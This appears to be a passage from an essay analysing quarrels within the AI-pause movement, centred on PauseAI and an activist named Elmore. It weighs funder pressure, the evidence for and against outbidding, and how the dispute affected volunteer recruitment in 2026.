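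Competition for funders probably mattered, though this is harder to establish. PauseAI expected to run out of money in October, so it had good reason to reassure donors in September. One commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to support PauseAI under broad rules against advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, and that the refusal had made PauseAI's leaders anxious about offending funders. If that is true, the funder encouraged the break without asking for it. No published record shows what PauseAI's leaders said about money when they wrote the letter. They had also objected to personal attacks on principle months earlier.

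There is little evidence of outbidding. Elmore may gain some donors and recruits by criticizing people by name, but no figures show how many, and she has clearly lost others. PauseAI responded by becoming more conciliatory, whereas a group engaged in outbidding would have tried to sound tougher. In 2026, governance-focused groups became more willing to call for a slowdown, but so did AI executives and members of Congress, after the same alarming news.

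No study appears to have measured how these disputes affected AI policy. The disputes did not stop people from joining. According to Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI gained about 100 volunteers a week after the Hugging Face attack and 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, soon after PauseAI's leaders disowned the American group. Elmore's volunteers found congressional offices far more receptive that month. Either group might have done better without the quarrel, but most of the new volunteers had probably never heard of it.
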